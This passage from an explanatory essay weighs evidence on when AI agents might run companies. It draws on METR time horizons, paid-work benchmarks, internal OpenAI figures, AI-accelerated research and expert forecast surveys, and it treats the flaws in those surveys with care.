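where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. In METR's early results, an agent's 80 percent horizon was typically about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, which makes b about 0.86. With that value, an agent with a horizon of 2,000 hours would reach 99 percent only on tasks shorter than about ten hours. Today's 40-hour horizon would shrink to about 12 minutes. These figures only illustrate the shape of the curve, because METR has too few short tasks to measure 99 percent reliability.

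The tasks also differ from management because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so an eight-hour task would take an experienced employee less than a day. A year-long task might be to rebuild a large program until it passed every test, but a company couldn't use such a test to decide whether to close a profitable factory.

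However, an agent could take over many of an executive's tasks long before its time horizon reached a year. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and much of an executive's year consists of short pieces of work, such as the 37 meetings a week in Porter and Nohria's study. Keeping these pieces consistent with each other is harder, since staff who are asked to accept a closure in November will remember what the company promised them in March.

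### An index, a price and a test of paid work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it. The record rose faster than its previous trend of about 14 points a year. The index is useful for comparing models when no single test suits all of them, but a point on it doesn't correspond to any amount of work.

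In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI of a given ability also gets cheaper very quickly. Stanford University's AI Index found that a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents two years later. Cheaper AI would help a business like the Stockholm café, where on many days the agent cost as much to run as the café took in, but it wouldn't bring in more customers. The newest models can still be expensive because people give them more to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

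The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. It contains 240 projects that represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

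The best score at launch was 2.5 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Eight months later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the best score would pass 50 percent in early 2027, but two data points are a weak basis for a trend.

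The average project takes less than a working week, so the time horizon would suggest much higher scores than these. Most of the projects involve pictures, sound or three-dimensional designs, which agents handle less well than code. Even a perfect score would leave much of a freelancer's job untested, because the projects don't require finding a client, working out what the client wants or dealing with a change of mind halfway through. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that such projects are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

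### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

AI companies have begun publishing internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents do the company's research work. According to Udinmwen, the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at checks on training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at complex code for running trained models.

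If agents succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks, their horizon on this work is roughly a thirteenth of the working week that METR's tests indicate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80 percent success. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon was about 12 minutes in September and grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied.

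Task length would have to double 13.3 times to go from 12 minutes to a working year. If each doubling took 3.6 months, agents would be able to do year-long tasks in OpenAI's offices four out of five times by late 2030. If each took seven months, they would reach that level in the summer of 2034.

Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The METR side is estimated from scores on Epoch's index, not measured by testing the same models on METR's tasks. Some of the jobs inside OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR relies mostly on tasks that people have completed. Anthropic, which has published less, may also be ahead. Still, the basic finding that agents do worse when the work comes from a real organisation fits the results from the freelance projects and Epoch's office tasks. A company considering an AI manager should expect the same.

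### Do abilities grow fastest where checking is cheap?

Developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can check each one. This suggests that AI should improve fastest at tasks where attempts are easy to check and slowest at those where results take years. The number of attempts that can be checked differs enormously between mathematics, materials and business.

| Field | What settles the answer | Answers checked in a year |
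|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer verifies the proof, in one minute for this example | 525,600 on one computer |
| Materials | A laboratory makes and measures a sample | About 2,400 at the pace of the Berkeley lithium laboratory |
| Business strategy | The company's results, which took about three years to reflect a new chief executive in Bandiera's study | Less than one per company |

The results so far mostly fit this pattern. In mathematics, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by late 2026 they were proving theorems that had been open for decades. In materials, AI has become much better at predicting which compounds are stable, which can be checked by calculation. But language models still write few sound recipes for making materials, and checking those requires a furnace. In business, newer models earn far more in simulations,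 but the real shop and café kept losing money.

These comparisons don't isolate the difficulty of checking results, because chemists also find recipes difficult and many cafés with human managers fail. METR's latest update tested judgment more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long warned against relying on narrow tests, said that weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. But these results cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether the models' judgment is improving more slowly than their programming.

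METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar rates of growth across fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, even though the horizons themselves were very different. If AI judgment had a horizon only a hundredth as long as that of AI programming but doubled as quickly, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the current pace. The METR evidence is limited because every field in the comparison already had scored tests, and nobody has a comparable series for decisions such as whether to close a factory.

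An AI can fail at a task even when its answers are easy to check. Engineers can quickly test the code that OpenAI's agents wrote by running it, yet the agents usually failed. An AI can also learn without easy checks, as the first ChatGPT learned to write helpful answers from people's opinions. Even so, easy checks probably explain much of the difference between AI's performance in mathematics and in materials. For business strategy, an AI also lacks the local knowledge and staff cooperation that a good decision requires, and faster training wouldn't supply them.

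### Could AI speed up its own improvement?

All the dates in the extrapolation would come earlier if AI sped up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that this was already happening. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the assessment estimated the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

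Cotra estimates that researchers must become about ten times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

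In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one. Before the assessment, even the most optimistic of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

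The evidence is hard to check. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Naam's data from OpenAI also suggest slower progress on real work. The forecast is about a research department, which is a small part of most companies. A company that had replaced its researchers with AI could still have human directors and executives.

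### What economists and AI workers expect

The most careful recent survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Five groups gave a probability for each of three scenarios for the end of 2030: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" with an excellent record of past predictions, and the general public.

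| Scenario | Research | Work and agency |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day |
| Moderate | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days |
| Rapid | Autonomous researchers cut years of research to months or even days | AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and can negotiate a book contract |

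An ability counts only if an AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not regulation or custom stops anyone from using it. Economists gave, on average, a 61.4 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress rather than slow progress. All five groups expected substantial advances by 2030.

The survey provides little direct evidence about new materials or AI-run firms. Each scenario combines many abilities, and respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall, so an economist could expect the moderate scenario without expecting autonomous laboratories to improve solar cells. Research timelines could also shrink to days in the rapid scenario without any new factories opening, because pilot plants and ageing tests would still take time.

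Abilities have also grown since the survey appeared in March 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours. Today's models seem to lie between the slow and moderate scenarios on software, and robots are further behind. The models succeed about half the time on METR's week-long tasks, but the moderate scenario requires them to complete almost all five-day jobs as reliably as a human.

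The economists expected much less change in the economy than in AI. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private medium-run forecasts of about 2 percent. Even in the rapid scenario, economists predicted 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. They contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

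### When a share of votes became a probability

The institute had used similar scenarios before, in a panel of AI experts whose results it published in November 2025. It asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress. The institute announced these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario, which is not what it had asked.

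Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure of a win. Similarly, one expert might be almost certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow". Another might see a 30 percent chance that everyone will choose "slow" and a 70 percent chance that nobody will. Both could answer 30 percent, if the second gives an average, but they expect very different futures.

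Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasters in 2030 even though no instrument can measure which scenario has come true. The institute nevertheless corrected the wording within a month, so the 23 percent now refers to the share of panel members. The 2026 survey asked respondents for their own probabilities, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

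Another of Bouchard's objections still applies. Respondents had no option below "slow", although that scenario already included robots that load a dishwasher and AI that resolves most customer complaints. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. Murphy replied that people who expected even less progress could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This fairly explains what the option means, but calling so much progress "slow" may still have led people to expect more.

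Wording can change forecasts greatly. When the institute asked people in 2023 for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for the chance as "one in" some number and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. People are unusually bad at estimating tiny probabilities, so forecasts about the scenarios are probably less sensitive to wording.

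A second example is closer to the question of AI-run companies. In a survey, the group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more than a list of tasks, but that alone can hardly explain a gap of 69 years, since a machine that did every task better would be able to do most jobs. At least part of the gap must come from how the questions were worded. Forecasts of when AI will "do the work of a chief executive" and when it will "be a chief executive" could therefore differ by decades, even if the same people made both.

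### Scenarios from governments

Governments have published scenarios without giving their probabilities. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four that it considered plausible. Progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI matches or exceeds people in most mental work.

In 2023, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies adopt capable but fairly narrow systems, and job losses provoke a public backlash. In "AI Disappoints", the technology improves a little but businesses struggle to make it useful. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", systems are so capable that people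 argue about whether they have general intelligence.

The OECD's scenarios are better for tracking capability, because observers can compare new models with four levels of progress. The British scenarios are more useful for thinking about AI-run companies, because they treat adoption as a separate uncertainty. However, British officials wrote them before AI agents could do a day's work, and today's systems already do some of what the officials had imagined for 2030.

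### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI would score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50 percent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more recent case. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the leading models had reached about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range.

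Forecasts that AI would replace whole occupations have tended to be premature. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none.

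A few well-known cases can't establish a rule, and a forecast that was too early may still come true later. But these cases are a reason to treat the two parts of the AI-company forecast differently. The extrapolation of task length could easily be too cautious. The date for the first large company with no people in charge could be too early, because it also depends on owners, courts and customers, and forecasters have usually expected them to change faster than they did.
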